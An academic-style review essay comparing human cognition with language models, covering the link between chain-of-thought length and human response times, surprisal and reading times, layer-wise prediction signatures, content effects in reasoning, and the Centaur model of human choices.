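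Chess provides evidence that people spend their time in roughly this way. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025), Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues analysed over 12 million games from the website Lichess, where players lose if they run out of time. To estimate how much thinking could help in a position, they compared the move that Stockfish, a chess program, chose after looking one move ahead with the one it chose after looking fifteen ahead, and measured how much better the second was. If a player can take an undefended queen, a deep search will probably choose the same move as a shallow one, so thinking has little benefit. The benefit is large if taking the queen would allow the opponent to checkmate a few moves later.

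Players spent more time on positions where deeper search led to a better move, and this relationship was closer in stronger players. It also became closer when Russek and colleagues estimated the benefit using only what the player could know at the time. This refinement is sensible because players can't know exactly how much a calculation will help before doing it. A simple model based on the actual disadvantage of losing time on the clock reproduced the general pattern.

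The argument uses Stockfish to estimate what deeper search is worth, so Stockfish does not have to think like a person. Russek and colleagues place their prediction at Marr's computational level and say that different strategies could produce the same behaviour. They don't claim that players consciously weigh the pros and cons of thinking longer. A player might simply slow down whenever several pieces can be captured, and this habit would often lead her to think longer when extra thought is useful.

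To show that reasoning models also use more tokens where those tokens help, one would need a similar estimate of how much a longer chain improves the answer to each problem. A correlation with human reaction times doesn't provide one. Vankov and colleagues suggest instead that models learned from examples in which harder problems came with longer solutions, and may reproduce this pattern without needing the extra tokens. They also report that changing the length of the chain had little effect on accuracy in five of six tasks, which counts against the claim that models use tokens where they help, though not against the correlation itself.

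Some evidence also suggests that people and models follow different rules for when to stop. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) compared successful and unsuccessful attempts at the same problem. People spent less time on failed attempts, while models wrote more. Correlating people's average times with models' average token counts across problems hides this difference. Suppose people take 8 seconds on an easy problem when they get it right and 6 when they get it wrong, and 20 and 14 seconds on a hard one. Suppose also that a model writes 400 tokens on the easy problem when it is right and 700 when it is wrong, and 2,000 and 3,000 on the hard one. Both averages are higher for the hard problem, so they rise together, even though people stop sooner on failed attempts and the model continues longer.

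Wang interprets the result as two stopping policies that respond to the same signal of difficulty in opposite ways. If so, even the rational-level match is only partial. But the theory doesn't require the policies to be the same, because the drawbacks of continuing may differ. A person who gives up on a puzzle can use the time for something else, whereas training a model with rewards for correct answers and little or no penalty for extra tokens favors continuing. Long chains may also contain more opportunities for mistakes, so that length causes some of the model's failures rather than resulting from them.

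## Tests of what the token-time match depends on

A reasoning model may write more on a hard problem because it needs the extra steps, or because its training examples gave long solutions to similar problems. Either would produce a token-time match, a correlation between the length of a model's chain of thought and people's reaction times. The two explanations predict different results when someone removes the chain, changes one feature of a problem, or trains the model differently.

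### Taking the chain away

Vankov and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B on six of the original tasks under five conditions. Three used the model's low, medium and high effort settings, which are supposed to produce reasoning chains of different lengths, and another removed the chain. They reasoned that if the match came from human-like reasoning in the chain, a shorter chain should lead to more mistakes and a longer one to fewer. Accuracy hardly changed in five of the six tasks.

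Vankov and colleagues want researchers to manipulate variables because correlations have misled them before. Brain-Score, for example, rates neural networks by how well they predict the brain's responses when people or animals recognise objects. When other researchers altered the images, they found that the predictions depended largely on the backgrounds rather than the objects.

Longer chains had little room to improve accuracy, because every reasoning model in the original study's data had already solved every arithmetic problem. The condition without a chain is more informative because accuracy could have fallen. The result in that condition is evidence against the hypothesis that GPT-OSS-120B needs its chain to solve most of these problems.

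The match could hold without that hypothesis, because a chain can be longer than necessary and still vary with the amount of work in the problem. Suppose a pupil works out an easy sum in 4 seconds and a hard one in 10, then spends as long again checking each answer. If her teacher tells her not to check, her times halve and her marks stay nearly the same. The hard sum takes her two and a half times as long as the easy one either way.

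This defence is weaker if the model doesn't need a chain of thought. The model may then be working out the steps in its visible answer, so the experimenters have only moved the work from the chain to the answer. But if it finds the answer within a few forward passes, it doesn't solve the problem in the chain, and the number of tokens is a poor count of its steps.

Other studies also suggest that much of the text in a chain is dispensable. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 study of openly available reasoning models, in which 30 to 60 per cent of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* reports using probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity, to detect when a model has settled on an answer. Stopping the chain at that point cut the number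 of tokens by up to 68 per cent with little loss of accuracy.

Goodfire also found that how often models keep writing after settling on an answer varies with task difficulty. If the number of superfluous tokens varies with difficulty, it changes the complexity profile and could make a model look more or less like a person than its useful tokens alone would. A fixed number would add the same amount to every task, leaving the differences between tasks unchanged.

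Yueqing Hu raised a related doubt in another letter to the journal in 2026, arguing that the text of a chain may influence what the model writes next without accurately representing the computation that leads to the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a chain's length can predict human times even if its text is not faithful in this sense, and that people's spoken reports do not directly reveal their thinking either. This is a fair defence of the correlation, but if a chain does not describe the model's computation, only its length can serve as evidence. Newell and Simon could also compare their puzzle solver's remarks with their program step by step.

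### Harder and easier sums

Vankov and colleagues also compared 12 sums with one-digit or two-digit numbers. People took longer over the two-digit sums, but GPT-OSS-120B wrote about as many tokens for both. The example chain in their letter comes from a different model, Qwen3-32B. Hu and Wang summarise the complaint as being about long chains for trivial problems such as 2 + 2.

De Varda and colleagues published a reply whose title states that reasoning traces "are linked to accuracy and capture key dimensions of problem complexity". According to Hu and Wang, the reply compared easier and harder sums in four ways and attributed the length of the chain for 2 + 2 to a floor effect, with token counts rising from a low minimum as problems become more complex. Pylyshyn's comparison ignores overhead such as this minimum, so a wordy answer to one trivial sum is not evidence of a different algorithm.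 Equal token counts for two kinds of sum would be evidence of a different algorithm if people reliably find one kind harder.

Hu and Wang tested the same four contrasts on a larger set of arithmetic problems, written in digits and in words. They compared addition with subtraction, sums without a carry with sums that need one, two numbers with three, and one-digit numbers with two-digit numbers. People took longer on the harder side of each contrast in both formats, and six of these eight differences were statistically significant. Hu and Wang also ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at three effort settings, which gave 48 comparisons, and the models produced longer chains for the harder problems in 47 of them. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B at high effort on one-digit and two-digit numbers in words, where the difference was practically zero.

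The 47 successes are not independent, since the models are closely related and the effort settings barely changed their arithmetic chains. They still rule out a crude version of the view that models write to a template, in which a model writes about the same amount for a sum whatever numbers it contains. They also suggest that the 12 sums in the letter were too small a sample, though both results could be right, because the models' difference could be in the same direction as the human one but much smaller.

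A less crude template could explain most of the contrasts. You can see that a problem has three numbers instead of two, or a minus sign, without solving it, and a model could have learned to write more for such problems. Carrying is a better test because it has no such visible sign, and someone has to consider 7 + 5 to notice that 47 + 25 needs a carry.

For people, carrying made a significant difference when the problems were written in digits (p = .007) but not when they were written in words (p = .26). GPT-OSS-120B also wrote significantly more tokens when digit problems required carrying, at all three effort settings. The smaller model followed this pattern less closely, and the effect in digits was not significant when Hu and Wang pooled the two models (p ≈ .08). They argue that general wordiness is unlikely to explain an effect that depends on the format and is clearer in the larger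 model.

The carry effect in digits is good evidence that the length of GPT-OSS-120B's chains depends on more than the visible form of a sum. The evidence that it depends on format in the human way is weaker. Hu and Wang compare a significant result with a non-significant one, which does not establish that the two differ. The human t statistics were 2.80 in digits and 1.13 in words, ignoring sign. If both effects had the same standard error, the difference between them would be

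(2.80 − 1.13) / √2 ≈ 1.2

standard errors, and a significant result usually needs about 2. So people themselves may not have a format-dependent carry effect for the model to reproduce. Sums with a carry also tend to contain larger digits, which could lengthen both people's times and the model's chain.

### Changing the effort setting

Hu and Wang ran their experiment mainly to find out whether the match between token counts and human times depends on how much effort a model is told to make. More effort might improve the match, or a medium setting might be best if low effort cuts the reasoning short and high effort adds needless text. They ran both GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort on six tasks, counting arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words as separate tasks.

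Every correlation within a task was positive and significant. The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.87 for the smaller model and from 0.27 to 0.91 for the larger one, but within each task they varied little across effort settings. They averaged 0.570 at low effort, 0.567 at medium and 0.562 at high, on a transformed scale that makes correlations easier to compare.

Hu and Wang then calculated Bayes factors, in this case the probability of the data if effort changes the match divided by their probability if it does not. The three factors were between 0.41 and 0.43, so the data were about 2.4 times as probable if effort makes no difference. Hu and Wang follow a convention that requires a ratio above 3 for even moderate evidence, so the result is inconclusive. Each comparison used only 12 pairs of correlations, from two related models on the same six tasks.

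The main difficulty is that the setting changed the chains very little, which a larger sample would not fix. In arithmetic, chains at high effort averaged about 1.0 times the length of those at low effort. Hu and Wang suggest that the setting only caps the length of the chain. If a model writes 80 tokens for a sum anyway, raising its limit from 500 to 5,000 makes no difference. They conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its tokens over problems, and that the match is robust to changes made afterwards. But an intervention that leaves the chains almost unchanged must also leave their correlation with human times almost unchanged. Hu and Wang acknowledge in their method description that a failed manipulation would make the result uninformative.

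Even a large change in length can leave the correlation unchanged. Multiplying every token count by the same number, like a uniform change of speed, does not affect a correlation, with or without logarithms. A setting could reduce the match only by changing the counts for some problems proportionally more than others, for example by shortening the chains for hard problems but not easy ones.

Effort settings have much larger effects in some other models. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, a study of whether features such as default options sway models' choices, estimated that in one condition OpenAI's GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much to run at low effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as much at medium effort. Repeating Hu and Wang's experiment on a model like this would be a stronger test of whether the match survives. For now, their null result mainly rules out that the match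 in the GPT-OSS models was an accident of the effort setting used in the original study.

The weak manipulation also matters for the letter by Vankov and colleagues, who used the same settings on the larger of these models. If low and high effort produce similar chains, we would expect similar accuracy, so their argument depends mostly on the condition with no chain.

### Students that imitate a teacher's reasoning

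Changing the training has a clearer effect. Companies often make small reasoning models by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce chains of thought generated by a large "teacher" model. The teacher in Hu, Peng and colleagues' *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) is DeepSeek-R1. The first Chinese phrase refers to someone who tries to copy how the people of Handan walk, fails and forgets his own walk. The second refers to a dye bluer than the indigo plant it comes from, and so to a student who surpasses the teacher.

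Hu and colleagues compared R1 with six of its students, which have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. They also tested DeepSeek-V3 and six models from the same families as the students, which stood in for the students before distillation. The base models received the same step-by-step instruction that Arthur had given DeepSeek-V3. All the models did the same six tasks. Within each task, Hu and colleagues correlated the logarithms of token counts with the logarithms of human times.

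| Models | Mean correlation with human times | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 95.9% |
| Six base models | 0.53 | 85.7% |
| Six students | 0.34 | 90.0% |

The students gave more correct answers than the base models, but their token counts matched human times less well. The fall from 0.53 to 0.34 was significant (p = .011).

The students' chains were about as long as R1's on average, with a similar spread of lengths, but the students did not write long chains for the same problems. Hu and colleagues standardised the token counts within each task, so that only the relative difficulty of the problems remained, and correlated the results between systems. R1's pattern correlated with the human one at 0.52. The students' patterns correlated with R1's at 0.32 on average, slightly lower than the 0.39 for the base models, which had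 never been trained to imitate R1.

Suppose, for example, that the teacher writes 200, 400 and 900 tokens for three problems, and the student writes 900, 200 and 400 for the same three. The averages and distributions of the lengths match perfectly, but the student writes the most on the problem where the teacher writes the least.

Hu and colleagues also propose a "Linear Inflation Law", under which students write about 2.44 times as much as their base model, whatever the problem. This cannot be literally true of individual problems, because multiplying every token count by 2.44 would have left the correlation with human times at 0.53, just as a uniform change in effort would. The pattern within tasks must also have changed. The 2.44 figure comes from a regression on average tokens divided by accuracy, so it describes how much more the students write overall per correct answer.

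They attribute the loss to a difference in what the two kinds of training reward. Reinforcement learning rewards R1 for reaching the right answer, so long chains persist where they helped. A student trained by imitation gets the same correction for a missing filler word as for a missing step in the argument, with no signal for which tokens mattered. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, since nobody trained the same small models with reinforcement learning for comparison.

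The table also makes it hard to accept the paper's conclusion that human-like cognition emerges from active reinforcement and not from imitation. DeepSeek-V3 and the base models are not reasoning models, yet their correlations are much closer to R1's than to the students'. Most of the match seems to come from something already present before the training that turns a language model into a reasoning model. The result does show that learning to write like a reasoning model is not enough to preserve the match.

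It is also some evidence against the suggestion by Vankov and colleagues that models merely reproduce the solution lengths in their training data. The students learned from a teacher, R1, whose chain lengths match human times quite well, and they still lost much of the match. But this is because they poorly imitated how R1 allocates tokens across problems. A student that copied the length of R1's chain for every problem would have R1's correlation of 0.64, even if the extra tokens didn't help it. Larger models may be better at learning such patterns.

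Some of the fall may also be due to how the measurements were made. Hu and colleagues ran each model only once on each problem, and Arthur found that averaging over many runs can raise the correlation. They also counted the base models' whole output but only the students' chain of thought. Neither difference obviously explains a fall this large, but repeated runs would show how much of it is noise.

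### Successes and failures on the same problem

The correlations so far compare different problems. Wang's study compared attempts at the same problem and found that people spend less time on failed attempts, while models write more. This matters because hard problems cause both long attempts and wrong answers. In *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, for example, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took a median of 2.0 seconds on surgery questions it answered correctly and 2.5 seconds on those it got wrong. It may have taken longer because it was failing, or because the questions it failed needed more work.

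Wang reanalysed the original study's published data, which included six reasoning models, for three tasks: the ARC grid puzzles, intuitive reasoning and relational reasoning. The statistical model gave each problem its own baseline, so that differences in difficulty between problems could not affect the result, and estimated how much longer or shorter successful attempts were than failed ones. The estimates are differences in logarithms, which the table converts to percentages assuming natural logarithms.

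| Task | People's successful attempts, compared with failed ones | Models' successful chains, compared with failed ones |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 27% longer | 24% shorter |
| Intuitive reasoning | 11% longer (not significant) | 28% shorter |
| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer |

The contrast between people and models is clearest for ARC. In relational reasoning, both took longer when they succeeded. In a joint analysis of the 58 relational problems that both groups had attempted, models instead took longer when they failed, but each model had failed only five to eight of these problems. The claim that models write more when they fail is therefore much better supported for ARC than for reasoning in general. *How AI agents search* found something similar for programs that look up information to answer questions. Their search records were mostly shorter when the answer was correct,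 but the differences were small and did not appear for every program.

Human times and model token counts can still agree across problems because the differences between problems are larger than those within a problem. In Wang's estimates for ARC, people take about 41 per cent less time on a puzzle that everyone solves than on one that nobody solves, and models write about 70 per cent less for a puzzle they all solve than for one they all fail. People are faster on the puzzles that more of them solve, but on any given puzzle the successful attempts tend to be slower. An analysis that ignored which puzzle an attempt belonged to could easily miss the second relationship.

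The result is evidence that the two systems use different stopping rules. It also counts against strong equivalence on ARC, because two systems that ran the same algorithm, including its stopping rule, should not show opposite patterns when they fail.

The evidence has a gap because each model attempted each problem only once. For a given puzzle, the analysis therefore compares models that failed with models that succeeded. A model that writes more and is less accurate than the others could produce a difference in length between the two groups, although the contrast with people remained when Wang allowed for differences between models and when Wang compared people with one model at a time. But the single-model result could have another explanation. Some puzzles may be harder for R1 than people's times suggest, and R1 may both write more on them and fail them. The failure would then reflect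 the puzzle's difficulty for R1 and would not be evidence about what makes R1 stop writing. These models, all from 2025 or earlier, failed most of the ARC puzzles, so there were many such cases.

People and models also behave differently during long attempts. People who spent longer on an ARC puzzle made more changes to the grid, so they were at least working on it. When Wang compared chains of similar length, the failed ones contained more expressions of doubt on ARC and more repeated phrases in relational reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote more on the relational problems it got wrong, so this pattern may not come from training models to reason.

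Wang proposes an experiment that would address several of these problems. Researchers would run the same model on the same problem many times, with a random token limit on each run, and ask for an answer when the model finishes or reaches the limit. If accuracy keeps rising with the limit, the extra tokens are useful, even if some of the longest attempts fail. If accuracy levels off while the chains keep growing, the model is writing more than the problem requires. Researchers could then check whether accuracy levels off later on problems that take people longer.

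## Reading times, errors and choices in models that answer directly

A language model that answers without a chain of thought has no chain length to compare with people's response times. Measuring its running time would not help, because every forward pass takes about the same amount of computation. A standard transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, sends each token through the same fixed set of layers. GPT-2 XL, for example, has 48 blocks of layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so the network performs about three billion operations per token whether it is continuing "The capital of France is" or "The capital of Illinois is". The computation per token rises somewhat as the text gets longer.

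These models have a nearly flat complexity profile when measured by running time, unlike people. Researchers who want a more informative comparison replace running time with other measures, such as how low a probability the model assigns to a word, how evenly it divides probability among answers, or how late in its layers its prediction stops changing. Each measure needs an extra assumption to connect it with human time. The first two are also properties of the model's output, so they cannot show how the model computed its probabilities, however well they predict what people do.

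### Surprisal and reading time

The surprisal of a word w in a context c is

s(w) = −log p(w | c),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the word. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Suppose that after "She spread the toast with" a model gives "butter" a probability of 1/2, "jam" 1/8 and "paint" 1/1,024. Their surprisals are 1, 3 and 10 bits. If a reader needs 200 ms for any word and 3 ms more for each bit, she spends 203 ms on "butter", 209 on "jam" and 230 on "paint". These times are invented, but they have the same form as T = a + bc, with bits in place of steps.

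John Hale proposed in 2001 that the effort of processing a word grows with its surprisal, and Roger Levy developed the idea in 2008. *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) summarises later evidence that surprisal from language models predicts reading times in eleven languages, and that the relationship was linear in more than 2.2 million data points from six English datasets.

Long words and rare words take longer to read, so researchers have to separate the effects of length and frequency from that of surprisal. *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) uses the common method of comparing two regressions. The first predicts reading times from word length, frequency and position in the sentence, and the second adds surprisal. Both also include properties of the previous word, because a difficult word often slows the reader on the next one. The model's score is how much surprisal improves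 predictions of reading times not used to fit the regressions.

For some years, language models that were better at predicting the next word also gave surprisals that fitted reading times better. In 2022 researchers found that among GPT-2 models of different sizes, the better predictors fitted reading times worse, and later work with larger sets of models confirmed this. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) describes a 2023 study of Pythia, a family of models whose developers published copies from many points in training. The fit to reading times improved over the first two billion tokens of training and then declined.

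One explanation is that large models predict rare words too well. They are trained on far more text than any person reads, so they can predict an unusual name or technical term that would surprise a human reader. Their surprisal for these words is therefore too low, and the reading times predicted from it are too short. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) adds that larger models also overestimate reading times for function words such as "of" and "the".

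Michaelov and Levy suggest that reading times mostly follow much simpler statistics, called n-gram probabilities. A bigram probability, for example, is the probability of a word given only the word before it. They base their argument on the timing of eye movements. Readers usually spend less than 250 ms on a word before moving on, and the eyes need over 100 ms to prepare a movement. The decision to leave a word therefore comes at most about 450 ms after the reader first looked at the previous word, when the brain is still activating that word's representation. This leaves readers little time to use a full interpretation of the sentence.

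To test this, Michaelov and Levy calculated n-gram surprisals from six collections of text, some with trillions of tokens, and compared them with eye movements on 2,449 words. Surprisal based on single-word frequency or on word pairs correlated best with reading times, and the correlation weakened as the sequences got longer. The Pythia models also matched reading times best at about the point in training when their predictions most resembled those of n-grams. This is correlational evidence from ordinary texts, and Michaelov and Levy accept that more distant context can affect reading. But if they are right, a table of word pairs has much of surprisal's ability to predict reading times, even though the table does not read.

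A harder test uses garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong interpretation. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most people first think the man hunted the deer, and slow down at "ran". *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) uses a method from 2021 in which researchers estimate the extra reading time per bit of surprisal from ordinary sentences, then apply that rate to garden paths. Suppose that ordinary sentences give 3 ms per bit, and that "ran" has 8 bits more surprisal than it would with a comma after "hunted". The predicted delay is 24 ms. If people slow down by 80 ms, researchers can't change the rate to fit, because they have already set it from ordinary sentences.

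Surprisal fails this test. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports earlier findings that surprisal predicts that garden-path sentences will be difficult but consistently underestimates how difficult. People seem to do some work on these sentences, perhaps rebuilding their structure, that a word's improbability doesn't measure. The paper also finds that surprisal from larger models predicts brain imaging data less well, as had already been found for reading times.

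Making a model more like a person in one respect does not reliably improve its fit to reading times. Michaelov and Levy cite several studies in which the fit improved after researchers limited the models' context or made the models favour recent words. But *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) found that a fading memory made the fit worse, even though it helped the models learn language. A better fit is therefore a poor guide to whether a model's memory resembles a reader's.

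### Signatures across the layers

A model always runs all its layers, but its prediction may settle at an early layer in some cases and at a late one in others. Researchers can check this with the logit lens. They take the model's internal state after an intermediate layer and apply the step that normally turns the last layer's state into probabilities. This estimates what the model would have predicted if it had stopped at that layer.

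Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, used this to look for conflict between answers. Many people asked for the capital of Illinois think of Chicago before they remember Springfield. For each layer, the researchers calculated

Δ = log p(correct answer) − log p(tempting answer),

which is negative while the model favours the tempting answer. Suppose that Δ is −0.5, −2, −1, 0.5, 1.5 and 3 in a model with six layers. The model prefers Chicago in the first three layers and Springfield from the fourth onwards, so its "time to decision" is four layers. A second measure, "change of mind", records how strongly it leaned towards the wrong answer before recovering, which is 2 in this example.

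They tested 18 language models, with 124 million to 405 billion parameters, and two vision models. On questions with a tempting wrong answer, the language models generally took more layers to settle on an answer. They also tended to show larger shifts in preference between answers, except in the two tasks that required reasoning. When asked for a capital, a medium-sized model, OLMo-2 13B, typically favoured the tempting wrong city at first and then switched to the capital. The smallest GPT-2 favoured the wrong city throughout, while the largest Llama model favoured the capital throughout.

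The second experiment compared such measures with human behaviour. People named capitals by typing them or choosing between two cities, sorted animals into categories with a mouse, judged syllogisms and recognised distorted pictures. The data included accuracy, reaction time, how often people pressed backspace and how far the mouse strayed towards the wrong category, as it might when someone classifies a whale as a mammal. Hu, Lepori and Franke first predicted these results from the model's final probabilities. Adding a measure of change across the layers often improved the predictions, including those of reaction times.

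The layer measures predicted behaviour better for some models, tasks and human measures than for others, and many combinations explained almost none of the variance. Larger models tended to predict people's choices between cities and judgments of syllogisms better, but did worse on the animal task. With so many combinations, some would appear to predict behaviour well by chance. Improvements in several unrelated tasks are still suggestive, especially since nobody had trained the models to reproduce human hesitation.

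Riccio and Maturo carried out a stricter test on reading. They wanted to know whether people read a word more slowly if a model settles on its probability late, even when the final surprisal is the same. For a model with L layers, let sᵢ be the word's surprisal after layer i. They define the word's resolution depth as

D = Σ vᵢ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|, where vᵢ = (i − ½)/L.

D is the average position in the network at which surprisal changes, weighted by the size of each change. Here are two invented words in a four-layer model.

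| Surprisal | Early word | Late word |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 12 bits | 12 bits |
| After layer 1 | 6 bits | 12 bits |
| After layer 2 | 4 bits | 12 bits |
| After layer 3 | 4 bits | 10 bits |
| After layer 4 | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Resolution depth D | 0.19 | 0.81 |

An ordinary surprisal study would treat these words as equally difficult. Using ten models and 81,957 words from eight English reading datasets, Riccio and Maturo found that people read words of the late kind, and the words after them, more slowly. Untrained networks did not produce the effect, so the network's design alone doesn't produce it. Shuffling the order of the layers made the prediction worse in seven of the eight datasets.

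Resolution depth improved the prediction only very slightly, by 0.00026 natural-log units per word, making a typical reading time about 0.026 per cent more probable. The improvement was clear in the pooled data (p = .001), but it varied so much between datasets that its average across them was not significant (p = .37). It is reasonable to think that the order of events in the network carries some information about human reading, but it adds little to what the final probabilities already provide.

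Layer measures bear more directly on Pylyshyn's question than surprisal does, because they concern what happens between input and output. But they don't measure how much computation the model uses, since a model that has settled on Springfield after ten layers still runs the other thirty. Engineers can make it stop early, and its running time would then vary with difficulty. Without that change, comparing layers with milliseconds assumes that a layer corresponds to a stretch of human processing time, and these correlations are the only evidence for that, and indirect.

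### Errors that follow content

Errors need no conversion from layers or probabilities into time. Consider two arguments:

1. All roses are flowers. Some flowers fade quickly. Therefore some roses fade quickly.
2. All roses are flowers. Some flowers are tulips. Therefore some roses are tulips.

Both have the same invalid form, since the flowers in the second premise need not be roses. But people accept arguments like the first far more often, because the conclusion is believable. Psychologists call this a content effect. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) compared the effect in people and several models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have memorised the answers.

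On syllogisms, people and all the models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. Even among problems of the same type, the models tended to get wrong the ones that people got wrong. On an easier task, completing inferences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…", people and models both did well, and content made little difference to their accuracy. The models' confidence, measured by the gap between the log-probabilities of their top two answers, was also lower on problems that took people longer, though less clearly for the syllogisms than for the inferences.

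The results were different for the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver has to choose the two cards that would test the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The right cards are D and 7, since only a D paired with something other than 3 would break the rule. Many people choose D and 3, the cards the rule mentions. People often do better when the rule is familiar, such as a minimum drinking age.

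There are six ways to choose two cards, so guessing gives the right answer one time in six. Participants as a group did not do significantly better than that, but the slowest 15 per cent, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on the realistic rules. The large models generally did better than people and also benefited from realistic rules, but they made different mistakes. They chose the D and 3 pair less often than people did and more often picked a card irrelevant to the rule, such as F. The models' confidence was unrelated to how long people took on this task.

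The bias toward believable conclusions that people and models share has at least two possible explanations. The models may have copied human mistakes from their training text, or people and models may both have learned to rely on what is usually true because that leads to the right answer in most situations. Lampinen and colleagues consider both explanations and cannot decide between them. The models' mistakes on the card task are evidence that they don't use a process identical to people's, but this evidence is not firm, since their errors looked more human under a different scoring method.

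Lampinen and colleagues found content effects in several newer Gemini models from Google, similar to those in the original comparison. They also found that asking strong models to reason step by step could reduce the effects, especially after a worked example, so a content effect in a model's direct answers may not persist when the model writes out its reasoning.

### Errors that follow word probability

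Other errors seem to come from the task language models are trained on, which is autoregression, or predicting each word from the words before it. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that models trained this way would be sensitive to the probability of the right answer, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. They expected the models to be less sensitive to the probability of the question.

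A shift cipher, for example, replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "cat" into "png". Decoding a message means moving every letter back by the same number of places, which takes as many steps for a sensible sentence as for a string of unrelated words of the same length. Yet the models decoded messages more accurately when the answer was probable text. They also did better with a shift of 13, which is common on the internet, than with a shift of 12, although 12 should be slightly easier for a system that counts letters.

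In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the researchers returned to the question with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did much better than its predecessors, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. The difference between common and rare versions of a task mostly disappeared, but it returned on harder problems, such as sorting words that all began with the same letter into reverse alphabetical order.

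Harder tasks sometimes made o1 use more tokens even when they barely affected its accuracy. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 per cent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 per cent, but used far more tokens for the second letters. The length of a chain of thought can therefore reflect how familiar a task is as well as how many steps it needs. These results are from 2024, and newer models may have lost much of this sensitivity.

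People are sensitive to probability too. Someone decoding "the cat sat on the m" will probably guess the rest, and will do it faster than with random words. A more distinctive prediction is that a person who conscientiously moves every letter back by the stated number should be about as accurate with 12 as with 13. A model's lower accuracy with 12 therefore suggests that it is doing something else, at least some of the time.

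### A model trained on human choices

Nobody had trained those models to make human errors, but Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Centaur, specifically to predict what people do in psychology experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes how they built it from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They turned 160 experiments into text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and trained the model to predict each choice from the description of the experiment and the participant's earlier choices. The parameters they added and trained amounted to only 0.15 per cent of the number in the original model.

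For people who were not in its training data, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice the person made. The original Llama assigned 56 per cent, and models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments assigned 57 per cent (these percentages are converted from the average log-likelihoods in the paper). Centaur also predicted choices in some kinds of experiment that its training had not included, such as logical reasoning.

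Its training data contained no response times, so Binz and colleagues used Hick's law to predict them. The law says that people's response times rise in a straight line with the entropy of their choices,

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the available options. With two options, H is 1 bit if each has a probability of one half, and 0.47 bits if the probabilities are 90 and 10 per cent. The closer the choice is to even, the longer people should take.

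The researchers regressed nearly four million response times on each model's entropies. The regression accounted for 87 per cent of the variance with Centaur's entropies, 75 per cent with Llama's and 77 per cent with those of the psychologists' models. This comparison is more informative than the 87 per cent alone, because that figure is a "conditional" R², which normally includes variance that the regression attributes to stable differences between groups in the data, such as some participants being slower than others. The researchers also took logarithms of both times and entropies, so the result doesn't show the straight-line relationship between time and entropy that Hick's law describes.

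In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue that the result only reflects how well Centaur predicts choices. LAPITHS is their framework for judging claims that a model is human-like. Entropy depends only on the choice probabilities, and developers trained Centaur to get those probabilities right. Centaur's computing time does not rise when people find a choice difficult.

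This criticism is mostly right. A table recording how often people choose each option would yield the same entropies, and would predict response times just as well without making any decisions. Da Pelo and colleagues overstate the point slightly when they say that a perfect model of choices would perfectly predict the variation in times under Hick's law, because the law is only approximate. The law's success across so many experiments is an interesting fact about people, but it gives no evidence that Centaur goes through the same steps as they do.

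They also score Centaur's "cognitive plausibility" on a well-known decision task. Participants choose one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to one planet and occasionally to another, and then choose an alien who may have treasure. Centaur scores 0.96 for matching people's performance but only 0.17 for sharing the mechanisms psychologists attribute to them, such as updating the value of an option after each reward. The mechanisms make up half the weight in the total score of 0.42. This score assumes a particular theory of how people do the task, and it doesn't count learning within the text that Centaur reads, because Centaur's parameters stay fixed.

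Their experiment is less convincing than the argument about entropy. They gave five ordinary language models extra information about the rewards in this task and found that these models predicted human choices almost as well as Centaur, with average errors of 0.54 to 0.58, compared with 0.51 for Centaur. But when they removed the reward information for the current trial, the error rose to 0.669 for one model and 0.688 for another, close to the 0.693 expected from guessing between two options. The models' success seems to have come largely from information about outcomes, so it does not show that ordinary models can do what Centaur does.

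In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) use Pylyshyn's strong equivalence to argue that Centaur is not a general model of cognition, because it covers only one task. They imagine a demon that can describe any task exactly, including the algorithm the participant uses, and can tell whether two descriptions are identical. People use different algorithms in different experiments, but Centaur always reads a text and produces the next token. If the demon compared all 12,720 pairs of Centaur's 160 experiments, it would find the same task every time, namely continuing a story about somebody else's experiment.

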